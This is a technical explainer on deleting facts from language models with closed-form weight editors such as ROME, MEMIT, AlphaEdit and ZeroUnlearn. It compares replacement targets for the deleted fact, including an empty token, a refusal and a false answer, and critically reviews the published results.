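# What to write in place of a fact when a closed-form edit deletes it from a language model

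## How a closed-form edit removes a fact, and why it must write something

A large language model learns facts from its training text, including some that nobody wanted it to learn, such as a person's home address or a copyrighted passage. Retraining the model without that text would remove them, but is too expensive to do for individual requests. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove a chosen fact from a trained model while leaving the rest alone, a task they call machine unlearning. Part of the motivation is legal, and *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points to privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and to the "right to be forgotten".

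One family of methods for deleting facts comes from knowledge editing, a field whose original purpose was to correct them. The best-known editors are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) and AlphaEdit. Each changes a few of the model's weight matrices, and computes the change by solving a least-squares problem instead of running many training steps on the weights. Such a change is called a *closed-form edit*. People have borrowed these edits for deletion because they are fast and change little of the model.

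*The Tokens Remember* (2026) defines an edit as replacing one answer with another, and unlearning as suppressing an answer until the model behaves as if it had never learned that answer. Because of its algebra, an editor can only replace answers, so anyone who uses one to delete a fact must also choose a *replacement target*, which is what the edit trains the model to produce in place of the deleted fact.

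### A store of keys and values

Editing methods represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, written (s, r, o). In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is in the city of" and the object is Seattle. A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model supplies the object.

Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector called its hidden state, and each layer of the model adds two things to it. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds its own output. In the MLP, a first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a long vector, and a second matrix, W, turns that long vector into the output.

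Closed-form editors change W, which they treat as a store. The input vector k is the *key*, which identifies the subject when taken at the last token of the subject's name. The output Wk is the *value*, which carries the model's information about that subject. Work on associative memory in the 1970s already used a single matrix to hold many key–value pairs, choosing the matrix that maps the keys to their values with the least squared error.

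Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found evidence for this picture in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements three times: once normally, once with noise added to the subject's name, and once with the noise but with one internal state restored to its clean value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single mid-layer state at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention contributions recovered 1.6.

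Treating the network as a store is useful for editing facts, but it poorly describes where the network keeps them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, repeated the tracing on each of 652 facts in another model, GPT-J, and found that ROME does not work better at the layers where the tracing places a fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Many facts also seemed to sit partly outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. This matters little when correcting a fact, since the edit works anyway, but it matters when deleting one, because changing what W returns for a key may leave other traces of the fact in place.

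### Stage one: finding the new value

An edit has two stages, and the first does not change the weights. ROME starts by computing k\*, the key for the subject. The vector at the subject's last token depends on the words before it, so ROME puts several short random texts before the subject and averages the resulting vectors. The edits were somewhat worse without these prefixes.

Next comes the new value, v\*. ROME intercepts the output of the MLP at the subject's last token, substitutes a trial vector z, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. It then adjusts z by gradient descent to make this loss small:

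$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right) \;+\; D_{KL}\left(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\right)$$

Here o\* is the replacement target, p is the prompt, the x_j are the N random prefixes, and P_z is the model's prediction with z substituted in. The first term falls as the target becomes more probable. The second penalises any change that z causes in the model's predictions for a neutral prompt p' of the form "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower when the edit changes its city. The search takes at most 20 steps, and the whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

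The result is a vector that would make the model produce the target if W returned it for the key k\*, but W still returns a different vector.

### Stage two: changing the weights

The second stage makes W return it. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are all the keys that W stored during training, and V₀ the matrix of their values. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while meeting one strict condition:

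$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K_0 - V_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k^* = v^*$$

The derivation takes a few lines. ROME assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means that $WK_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T$. The strict condition adds one term to that equation, giving $\hat{W}K_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T + \Lambda k^{*T}$, where Λ is an unknown vector (a Lagrange multiplier). Subtract the first equation from the second and V₀ drops out. Write C for $K_0K_0^T$, pick the Λ that satisfies the condition, and the ROME update follows:

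$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^T}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The difference v\* − Wk\*, new value minus old value, is the *residual*. The row vector $(C^{-1}k^*)^T$ determines how much the output for each key changes, and the denominator is a number that scales the update so that the output for k\* changes by exactly the residual. Nobody has the list of keys from training, but the formula requires only C, which records how strongly each direction appears in the keys. ROME estimates C from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia text. The inverse of C makes the change smaller along directions that appear strongly in the keys.

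Two dimensions are enough to watch it work. Take C as the identity matrix, a key k\* = (1, 0), an old value (2, 0) and a new value (0, 1). One matrix that returns the old value is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

since its first column is what it returns for (1, 0). The residual is (0, 1) − (2, 0) = (−2, 1). With C as the identity, $C^{-1}k^*$ is just (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. The update is therefore the column (−2, 1) times the row (1, 0):

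$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), as it should. The key (0, 1) is orthogonal to k\*, so its output is (1, 1) both before and after the edit. For a key in between, such as (0.6, 0.8), the output changes by 60% of the residual, which is how an edit can damage neighbouring facts.

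ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands. It gives up the strict condition, which thousands of facts could not all meet without damage, and minimises the error on old and new pairs together. The update to add to W is

$$\Delta = RK^T\left(C + KK^T\right)^{-1}$$

K now holds the keys of the facts in the batch, one per column, and R holds their residuals in the same order. C again summarises the old keys, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets the weight of the old facts relative to the new ones.

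Because MEMIT compromises, it can fall short of the requested value. In the toy example, with the same C, this formula gives a new value of (1, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the requested one. In a real model, the shortfall depends on how C compares with the new keys. MEMIT also edits several layers in turn, six in GPT-J. It finds the desired hidden state at the last of these layers, gives each layer an equal share of the remaining gap, and remeasures the gap after each change. After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time.

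Researchers still use these formulas. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) builds on MEMIT's formula to study edits that should carry over between languages, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same residual R but adds a projection matrix P that confines the update to directions the stored keys hardly use, so that (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ and the old facts keep their values. Since few directions are entirely unused, the method treats a direction as free when its eigenvalue in C is below 0.01, which makes the protection approximate in practice.

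### The blank in the formula

In the ROME update, the key k\* comes from the subject's name, C comes from Wikipedia text, and W is the weight matrix before the edit. Only v\* depends on the replacement target, and it appears only in the residual.

This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose two people delete the same fact with ROME, one writing "dummy" and the other writing "Paris". Their edited matrices differ only in the vector that multiplies the row $(C^{-1}k^*)^T$. The same other keys feel both edits, in the same proportions, and the target settles what those keys receive. (With MEMIT this holds exactly within one layer. Changes to an early layer alter the keys that reach later ones, so there the target has a second, indirect effect.)

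The formula needs a v\*, and a request to delete a fact doesn't supply one. Li and colleagues' definitions of the two tasks show the gap. An edit requires the model's output on the chosen prompts to *equal* a given answer, while unlearning requires it to *differ* from the old answer. A least-squares formula needs a specific target, so it can't solve for "anything except the old answer".

There is also no neutral vector to use as v\*. Setting v\* to the old value makes the residual zero, so the fact stays. Setting v\* to the zero vector removes this MLP's contribution for this subject, but later layers still predict a next word from whatever remains, and the editor has no say in which word that is.

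Refitting the matrix W on every stored pair except the unwanted one does not remove the fact in practice. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that this refit has a closed-form solution, but one that requires the original values from training, which nobody can recover. Using the values W returns today instead gives back the same W, unwanted fact included, because W already fits those values perfectly. Wang and colleagues replace the formula with an optimisation that pushes the outputs for the unwanted keys as far as it can from their current values.

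Stage one can also run without a target answer. *Fact erasure*, which Hase and colleagues introduced as a variant of the editing problem, lowers the probability of the true answer without specifying a replacement. But gradient descent still ends at some vector, which goes into the formula as v\*. The edit therefore still writes something definite, though the person who requested the deletion didn't choose it.

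*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent method built for deletion, also needs a new value to write in place of the old one. It multiplies W by a correction instead of adding one, and its formula forces the new value to be orthogonal to the old, as (0, 1) is to (2, 0) in the toy example. This constraint still leaves every direction orthogonal to the old value open, so the method also needs a target. It uses a neutral one, such as the token that marks the end of a text.

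### The logit lens

A successful edit changes the model's final answer. To find out what happened on the way there, researchers often use the *logit lens*, which reads a hidden state from the middle of the network as if it were the last one. A model normally turns its final hidden state into word probabilities by normalising it and multiplying by an output matrix, $W_U$. The logit lens does the same to the hidden state h of any earlier layer:

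$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}[h]\,W_U$$

The result is a score for every word in the vocabulary, which softmax turns into probabilities. This works because each layer adds to the hidden state, so the lens simply skips the later additions. In GPT-2, the readings get closer to the final answer layer by layer. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used the lens on edited models and often found the "deleted" answer among the most probable words in the middle layers, even though it was gone by the end. An attacker can therefore use the lens to try to extract a deleted fact.

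Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM, GPT-Neo and the smallest OPT model. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT, its top word was often the input word. It also systematically favours some words over others. Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small trained correction for each layer. If the logit lens finds the old answer after a deletion, that is good evidence that a trace survives, but on a model where the lens works badly, failing to find the answer is only weak evidence that it is gone.

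### Five ways to fill the blank

Researchers have tried five kinds of target. The table gives an example of each for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", whose correct completion is Seattle.

| Replacement target | What stage one optimises | Completion after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty target | Raise the probability of a token that conveys nothing | "dummy", or the text simply ends |
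| Refusal target | Raise the probability of a phrase that declines to answer | "I don't know" |
| False-answer target | Raise the probability of a plausible wrong object | "Paris" |
| Flat target | Raise the entropy of the next-token distribution | Almost any word, none much likelier than the rest |
| No set destination (fact erasure) | Lower the probability of "Seattle" | Whatever word now ranks first |

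Writing a false answer is the editors' standard use. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a wrong object to write over it. The empty target requires the smallest change to this procedure, replacing the wrong object with a word like "dummy" or the end-of-text token. Patil and colleagues count "dummy" and "I don't know" as two versions of one defence, but a user would see "dummy" as a glitch and "I don't know" as an answer. Their flat target does more than the table suggests, because it raises the entropy of the logit-lens readings at several layers as well as at the output.

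Targets can also be whole sentences. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, wrote three replacement answers to a question about books by an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The first was "dummy", and the second named a made-up cookery book. The third, which they call avoidant, disclaimed any information about her books and then recommended *Pride and Prejudice*.

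The arguments over these targets are about whether somebody can still recover the deleted answer from the edited model, whether the model starts producing made-up answers, whether an outsider can tell that a deletion took place, and how much the edit harms neighbouring facts. Neighbouring facts are those that resemble the deleted one and should survive, such as the city of another Seattle landmark.

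When a study changes the target and the editor together, it is hard to tell which one caused the result. Hossain and Kagal tested every combination of the two, and the best target depended on the editor. ROME passed their statistical test of forgetting only with "dummy", and that edit badly damaged the rest of the model. With the two longer targets, the model edited by ROME gave no output for part of the test. IKE, which puts worked examples into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, passed only with the false answer.

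## The case for an empty token

A false-answer target needs a plausible wrong object for every fact. CounterFact supplies one for each record, but lists of facts to delete usually don't include them. Wang and colleagues compiled 332,036 facts from Wikipedia for deletion and had no replacements. An empty target avoids this problem because the same token can replace a mother tongue, an employer or a home address. To delete the facts with MEMIT, they replace the object in each one, such as "French" in "The mother tongue of David is French", with the end-of-text token.

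End-of-text is the usual choice when people delete with MEMIT. Patil and colleagues used the word "dummy" instead, with both ROME and MEMIT. Strictly, a Space Needle "in the city of dummy" is a falsehood too, but it won't mislead anyone. Patil and colleagues tested false answers as well, while ruling them out for real use, since nobody wants a model to answer sensitive questions wrongly. (The word "empty" varies between papers. The "empty set" of Li and colleagues consists of sentences such as "I don't know", which are refusal targets in the terms used here.)

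A single token should also be easy to write into the model, since stage one has only one probability to raise. The measurements only partly support this. Patil and colleagues report a rewrite score, the rise in the target's probability as a percentage of the largest possible rise. For ROME on GPT-J with CounterFact, the score was 99.58 with "dummy" and 98.74 with "I don't know", so both were easy to write. With MEMIT it was 87.54 for "dummy" and 97.68 for a false answer. Perhaps MEMIT falls short of its target value, and this lowers the score more for "dummy" because it starts out less probable than a plausible city like "Paris". But on zsRE, a set of short question-and-answer pairs, MEMIT scored higher with "dummy" (91.34) than with the false answer (85.86). Patil and colleagues chose "dummy" over "I don't know" for their main experiments because it leaked the deleted answer less often.

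Wang and colleagues object that even an empty target adds something to the model. They argue that a model has finite capacity, so 332,036 new links to the end-of-text token may disturb its other abilities. This objection applies to every target, since a closed-form edit always writes a value. Wang and colleagues still start their own optimisation from MEMIT's end-of-text edits, because random starting points often gave poor results.

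### ZeroUnlearn's three terms

The most developed use of the empty target is ZeroUnlearn, which Lin and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that pointing a key at a neutral token is not enough, because the new value can still resemble the old one. Their objective therefore has a term for the resemblance:

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \|M_f^T \hat W K_f\|^2 + \|\hat W K_f - M_n\|^2 + \|\hat W K_0 - M_0\|^2$$

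The columns of K_f are the keys of the forget set (the facts to delete), and the columns of M_f are their old values. M_n holds the neutral values that should replace the old ones, by default a representation of the end-of-text token. K₀ and M₀ hold the keys and values of 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, which represent everything the model should keep.

The first term is zero when the new values are orthogonal to the old ones. The second pulls the new values towards the neutral state, and the third keeps other outputs where they were. Minimising the sum would trade the three off against each other, but Lin and colleagues want the first to be exactly zero. So they multiply W from the left by a matrix D that removes any component along the old values.

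To do this they take a matrix V whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the old values (a singular value decomposition of M_f supplies them). The projector

$$P = I - VV^T$$

removes from any vector the part that lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone. They then set D = PD̃, solve for D̃ with an extra term that keeps D̃W close to W, and arrive at

$$D = P\,(A + W)\,W^T\left(W(B+I)W^T\right)^{-1}$$

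with $A = M_nK_f^T + M_0K_0^T$ and $B = K_fK_f^T + K_0K_0^T$. The replacement target enters only through M_n. The edited matrix is Ŵ = DW.

### What the projector does to every other input

AlphaEdit's projector multiplies the update from the right, where the keys come in. ZeroUnlearn's multiplies the whole matrix from the left, where the outputs leave. For any key k at all,

$$V^T\hat W k = V^TP\,\tilde D\,W k = 0$$

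because $V^TP = 0$. No input can make the edited matrix produce anything along the old values of the deleted facts, whether or not it has anything to do with them.

The two-dimensional example from the previous section makes this concrete. W returned (2, 0) for the key (1, 0), and the requested new value was (0, 1). The old value lies along the first axis, so P deletes the first coordinate of every output. With $K_0K_0^T$ as the identity, the formula gives

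$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the key (1, 0) this returns (0, 1/3), which is orthogonal to the old value and a third of the way to the requested one. The other key, (0, 1), returned (1, 1) before the edit. ROME left that output unchanged, but ZeroUnlearn changes it to (0, 1). The third term of the objective can't prevent this, because the first coordinate stays zero for every choice of D̃.

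The construction settles the trade-off between forgetting and the model's capacity in favour of forgetting, although Lin and colleagues write that it avoids the trade-off. They point out that deleting n facts removes at most n directions, which for 50 facts in Llama-3.2-3B is 50 out of 3,072. But the damage depends on how much other facts use those directions, and neighbouring facts are the most exposed. If the values of two Seattle landmarks share a component that makes "Seattle" likely, deleting the location of the first removes that component from the second. The damage is limited because the projector acts only on the MLP outputs of the edited layers, and the hidden state still carries what the other layers and attention add to it. For the same reason, the old answer can survive in the model even though the new value is exactly orthogonal to the old.

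### Fifty facts

In the first test, Lin and colleagues edited three layers to delete 50 CounterFact facts at a time, over ten random draws. They report that the score for the true answer fell from 18.20 to 0.40 on Llama-3.2, Meta's three-billion-parameter model. AlphaEdit lowered it to 2.60 and MEMIT to 17.00, while ROME left it at 18.20.

The paper defines this score as the average probability of the true answer, but the CounterFact numbers look like the percentage of facts that survive the edit. Ten draws of 50 facts would give exactly the reported mean of 0.40 and spread of 0.80 if one fact survived in two of the draws and none survived in the other eight. A score of zero would then mean that the true answer is no longer the most probable, though it could still be a close second.

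Accuracy on neighbouring facts (the specificity score) fell by about a quarter, from 19.60 to 14.90, as expected from the algebra. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the model. On Qwen-3, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, MEMIT lowered the score for the true answer from 14.40 to 0.80 and barely changed specificity, which went from 12.84 to 12.82. ZeroUnlearn lowered the true-answer score by a further 0.8 points, to 0.00, but reduced specificity by more than a quarter, to 9.38.

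### A thousand facts

P removes more directions as the number of facts grows, so for longer lists Lin and colleagues switch to a gradient-based method, ZeroUnlearn-GD. They go back to adding an update to W and place a projector on the right, as AlphaEdit does. Keeping the other stored outputs now becomes the strict condition, while orthogonality to the old values becomes a penalty.

The new objective also has an exact solution, but the paper's formula for it requires inverting a d² × d² matrix, where d is the width of the model. At d = 1,000 that matrix has a trillion entries, and the time to invert it grows with d⁶. The paper instead uses gradient descent on the weights, which reaches the same optimum if it runs long enough, because the objective is convex. The large inversion seems avoidable, though. The paper's equation reduces to QXH + X = Z, with Q and H symmetric. In the eigenvector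 bases of Q and H, solving it takes one division per entry, and the total time grows with d³.

The table gives their results for 1,000 facts on Llama-3.2. The last row comes from a separate test of the original closed-form method on growing lists.

| Method | True answer, CounterFact | True answer, reworded prompt | Neighbouring facts | True answer, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.10 | 19.60 | 20.59 | 33.76 |
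| ROME | 21.90 | 19.55 | 20.47 | 33.67 |
| MEMIT | 13.80 | 14.45 | 17.75 | 29.78 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.40 | 10.20 | 15.68 | 27.66 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.00 | 5.10 | 12.41 | 25.29 |
| ZeroUnlearn, closed form | 6.73 | 8.45 | 12.20 | 20.67 |

On CounterFact, the gradient variant deletes the most, and its clearest lead over AlphaEdit is on reworded prompts. It also loses 40% of the neighbouring facts, compared with 24% for AlphaEdit and 14% for MEMIT. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rises only from 12.88 to 13.05, so the model keeps its general command of language. The closed-form version does not scale as well, and at 1,000 facts it leaves more true answers in place and damages more neighbouring facts than AlphaEdit does.

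The starting score of 22.10 affects how to read these results. Unlike Patil and colleagues, Lin and colleagues did not restrict the test to facts the model knows, so the model did not give the true answer for more than three-quarters of the "deleted" facts even before the edit.

Deletion has little effect on zsRE, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why. The scoring may be part of the reason. A score of 33.76% on 1,000 questions doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers, which suggests partial credit for parts of an answer. If the test supplies the first correct token before scoring the second, then "Obama" stays easy to predict after "Barack", however well the edit suppressed "Barack". The closed-form version lowers the score further, to 20.67, but accuracy on the other zsRE facts also falls, from 29.55 to 20.48, so much of that drop looks like general damage. Results on two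 more benchmarks are just as modest. On MQuAKE, a set of single questions taken from longer chains of reasoning, ZeroUnlearn-GD lowers the score from 48.33 to 24.55, and AlphaEdit does about as well, at 24.71. On the easiest part of RWKU, a benchmark about real-world knowledge, the closed form only lowers the score from 39.66 to 35.70.

### A baseline that did nothing

ROME's row in the table is nearly identical to the unedited model's. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Patil and colleagues, who used ROME to write "dummy" into GPT-J almost perfectly, one fact at a time. A thousand ROME edits in a row might well interfere with each other, but that should also damage the model, and perplexity rose only from 12.88 to 12.89. The edits seem to have hardly changed the model's behaviour.

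The choice of layers may be the problem. When Lin and colleagues traced facts through the Llama models, the subject's last token mattered most in the early layers. Editing there harmed the models, so they moved to the middle layers, where the *prompt's* last token matters most, but still took their keys from the subject's last token. By the middle layers, attention may already have copied the information about the subject to later tokens, so changing it at the subject would have little effect on the answer. If ROME edited those same layers, that would explain its row. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) compared the two token positions on Llama 3 and 3.1 and found that editing at the subject's last token made the models forget more of what was targeted and keep more of the rest.

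So the ROME row isn't evidence that ROME can't delete facts, and we can learn little from ZeroUnlearn's lead over it. MEMIT's row is somewhat suspect too, because MEMIT reliably wrote thousands of new answers into GPT-J. AlphaEdit clearly worked in this setup, so ZeroUnlearn's lead over AlphaEdit is more informative than its leads over the other two.

### How much the token itself contributes

All of those rows compare editors, so they don't show whether end-of-text was a good target. Lin and colleagues ran two further tests relevant to that question, both using the same closed-form editor and 50 facts per draw.

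The first experiment removed the neutral end-of-text target and kept the projector. On Qwen-3 with zsRE, the score was 30.63 before any edit, 25.64 with the projector alone and 25.35 with both. The target contributed more on the two Llama models (36.02 against 32.67 on Llama-3.1, and 30.03 against 27.85 on Llama-3.2), but the results varied by three to four points from one draw to the next.

The second test swapped the target on Llama-3.2. The CounterFact score for the true answer was 0.40 with end-of-text, 1.00 with "I don't know." and 0.20 with "Hello." The zsRE scores were 27.85, 27.01 and 27.14, in the same order. Neighbouring facts scored slightly better with "I don't know.", at 16.38 against 14.90 for the other two, but the difference was again within the variation between draws. A greeting deleted facts as effectively as the empty token did. With this editor, most of the deletion seems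 to come from the projector, so the remaining reasons to use an empty token are that it is convenient and doesn't mislead anyone. The target may matter more for other editors, which have no such projector.

### An answer that stops dead

The obvious objection to an empty target is that a user who gets "dummy" or a blank reply can't tell a deliberate deletion from a broken program. In *From Evasion to Concealment*, Gu, Huang and colleagues fault earlier unlearning work for aiming at nonsensical responses or stock refusals.

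The empty token may also affect other answers about the same subject. The key identifies the subject, so the model retrieves the new value whenever the Space Needle is mentioned, including in questions about its height or architect. "Paris" would be implausible in most of those answers, but a text can end almost anywhere. ROME's second loss term guards against this with one neutral prompt about the subject, and ZeroUnlearn's objective has no equivalent. The specificity score wouldn't detect this because it tests other subjects.

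A defender of the empty target can answer that deletion and wording are separate jobs. The edit removes the fact, and later fine-tuning teaches the model to decline politely where it would otherwise stop. A developer could also skip the fine-tuning and have the surrounding software print a notice whenever a reply is blank. This division seems reasonable, but neither Patil and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tried it. Fine-tuning also changes the weights again, so a developer who uses it has to repeat the deletion tests afterwards.

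## The case for "I don't know" and refusals

A single edit with a refusal target replaces the deleted answer and gives the user a sentence that makes sense, so nobody has to fine-tune the model afterwards. Li and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach.

In a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Li and colleagues start from the premise that a model should behave after a deletion as if it had never seen the fact. Developers usually train chat models to admit ignorance when asked about something unfamiliar. A model that has lost a fact should therefore say that it doesn't know, and an ordinary edit can produce that behaviour if its target is a refusal.

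In symbols, let X be the set of questions to forget, and let ∅ₓ be a refusal for question x. The edited model must satisfy

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = \begin{cases} \varnothing_x & \text{if } x \in X \\ f_{\text{old}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model that meets this condition also meets the definition of unlearning, which only requires the output to differ from the true answer. But a model that answers "dummy" or "Paris" meets that definition too, so the definition doesn't determine what the replacement should be. The case for a refusal depends instead on the claim about what a model that didn't know the fact would do.

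That claim is doubtful, because models often guess at facts they were never trained on. Hossain and Kagal used as their reference a Llama-2 model that had never trained on the authors to be forgotten. Its answers about those authors scored 0.41 for overlap with the true ones, which looks more like guessing than declining (though a refusal that repeats the question would also share some words). A defender can reply that a guess isn't worth imitating. Li and colleagues also argue that a refusal is a better answer than random tokens or a misleading phrase. This argument seems stronger to me than the first, but it concerns how a chatbot should respond to users and doesn't depend on what a retrained model would do.

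### Tests on three models

Li and colleagues deleted facts from Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One test set has 217 questions about real authors and world facts, which the models learned in their original training. The researchers deleted the answers to 40 of these questions and used the rest to check for damage. The other set, PISTOL, has 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. The researchers fine-tuned the models until the models answered all 400 correctly, then deleted 20 of the answers. For the basic targets, they drew sentences at random from a list of ways to say "I don't know".

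The table gives the share of the true answer's words that appear in the model's answer, first for deleted facts (lower is better) and then for retained ones (higher is better). Before any deletion, the share on real facts was 0.82 for Llama-2 and 0.86 for Mistral.

| Method | Llama-2, real facts | Mistral, real facts | Llama-3.1, real facts | Llama-2, PISTOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.05 / 0.25 |
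| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.37 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.94 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | not reported | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 / 0.01 | not reported | not reported | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.25 / 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.18 / 0.86 |

All the editors except WISE are closed-form. WISE keeps its changes in a separate side memory. The last two rows show gradient-based unlearning methods. Gradient difference makes the true answers less likely while training on retained facts, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model towards "I don't know".

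Li and colleagues combine the two numbers by subtracting the deleted share from 1 and adding the retained share. A perfect deletion scores 2, while a model that is unchanged or completely broken scores about 1. On Llama-2's real facts, AlphaEdit scores 1.61 and gradient difference 1.32. AlphaEdit also holds up best when GPT-4 rewords the questions, with the deleted share rising only from 0.08 to 0.14. On Mistral, however, gradient difference scores higher, at 1.52 to AlphaEdit's 1.40. On Llama-3.1, AlphaEdit has the best score of the four methods tested, but the model still produces half of the deleted words.

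On PISTOL, AlphaEdit removes most of the other contracts along with the ones it is meant to delete. When Li and colleagues deleted 40 contract facts from Llama-2 instead of 20, the score on retained contracts fell to 0.01, while the score on real-world facts stayed at 0.73. This may be because AlphaEdit's projection protects the directions that general text uses, and questions about invented contracts probably share directions that general text hardly uses. On Mistral, however, the same edit also reduced the score on real-world facts to 0.02, which this explanation doesn't cover.

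ROME and MEMIT broke the models completely. MEMIT's failure is surprising because it handled thousands of edits in GPT-J. One possible cause is that Li and colleagues, to save computation, used only 1,000 text samples for MEMIT and AlphaEdit to estimate the matrix C, which determines how strongly the formula protects old facts.

All the editors in this study wrote refusals, so the results compare editors and, later, wordings of the refusal. They don't compare a refusal with "dummy" or a false answer, though Hossain and Kagal did vary the target that way. The closest to a controlled comparison here is between AlphaEdit and DPO, since both aim at "I don't know" and only AlphaEdit is closed-form. AlphaEdit does better than DPO on Llama-2's real facts (1.61 to 1.09) and worse on PISTOL (1.20 to 1.68).

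### Refusals that fit the question

With a random refusal as its target, AlphaEdit sometimes made the model produce stray tokens, such as times of day, instead of a sentence. Li and colleagues therefore had the model write its own refusals, in a procedure they call self-improvement:

1. Before any edit, the model receives an instruction to answer as if it had no knowledge, while naming the things the question mentions.
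2. It also receives three worked examples. For the author of Harry Potter, the example answer is "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter."
3. The model writes a refusal in this style for each question to be forgotten.
4. The editor uses that refusal as the replacement target for that question.

The model writes the refusal before the edit deletes the fact, so the target could include the answer. Li and colleagues don't describe a check for this, though anyone using the method on private data would want one.

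They measured the effect on 20 real facts in Llama-2. For AlphaEdit, tailored refusals cut the deleted share on reworded questions from 0.21 to 0.10 and slightly lowered the retained share, from 0.74 to 0.70. For WISE, tailoring lowered the deleted share on reworded questions from 0.56 to 0.48 but raised it on the original questions from 0.26 to 0.46. MEMIT's retained share, already low at 0.21, fell to 0.05 with tailoring.

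Twenty participants, aged 21 to 32 and all with at least a bachelor's degree, then rated the models' answers. They judged whether the model had forgotten the fact. If it had, they scored the answer from one to five on trustworthiness (whether it was free of misleading, harmful or garbled content) and on semantic entailment (whether it showed that the model understood the question). Tailored refusals raised the entailment ratings of both AlphaEdit and WISE. Trustworthiness rose for AlphaEdit and fell slightly for WISE, which still ranked first.

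The entailment result is almost guaranteed, because the model was instructed to name the things in the question and answers that do so are rated higher. The trustworthiness result is more informative, but it excludes every answer in which the deletion failed. WISE can therefore rank first for trustworthiness while still revealing much of the information it was meant to delete.

### One refusal for several questions

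Many questions can share one "I don't know", whereas a false-answer edit needs a different answer for each question. Li and colleagues used this to reduce the number of edits by joining several questions into one prompt and editing the model to answer it with a single refusal. With 80 facts to delete from Llama-2, merging five at a time leaves 16 edits.

| Questions per edit | Number of edits | ROME, deleted / retained | MEMIT, deleted / retained |
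|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.004 / 0.009 | 0.003 / 0.000 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.011 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.018 / 0.418 | 0.073 / 0.705 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.045 / 0.667 | 0.054 / 0.700 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.139 / 0.678 | 0.308 / 0.789 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.612 / 0.791 | 0.587 / 0.827 |

Merging makes ROME and MEMIT, which destroyed the model without it, competitive with AlphaEdit. Li and colleagues report that both score highest at five questions per edit, with 1.622 for ROME and 1.632 for MEMIT, against 1.636 for AlphaEdit without merging. Their appendix, however, gives MEMIT 1.646 at five questions, slightly above AlphaEdit, and 1.632 at four. At ten questions per edit, most of the deleted answers come back, which Li and colleagues attribute to the length of the merged prompt.

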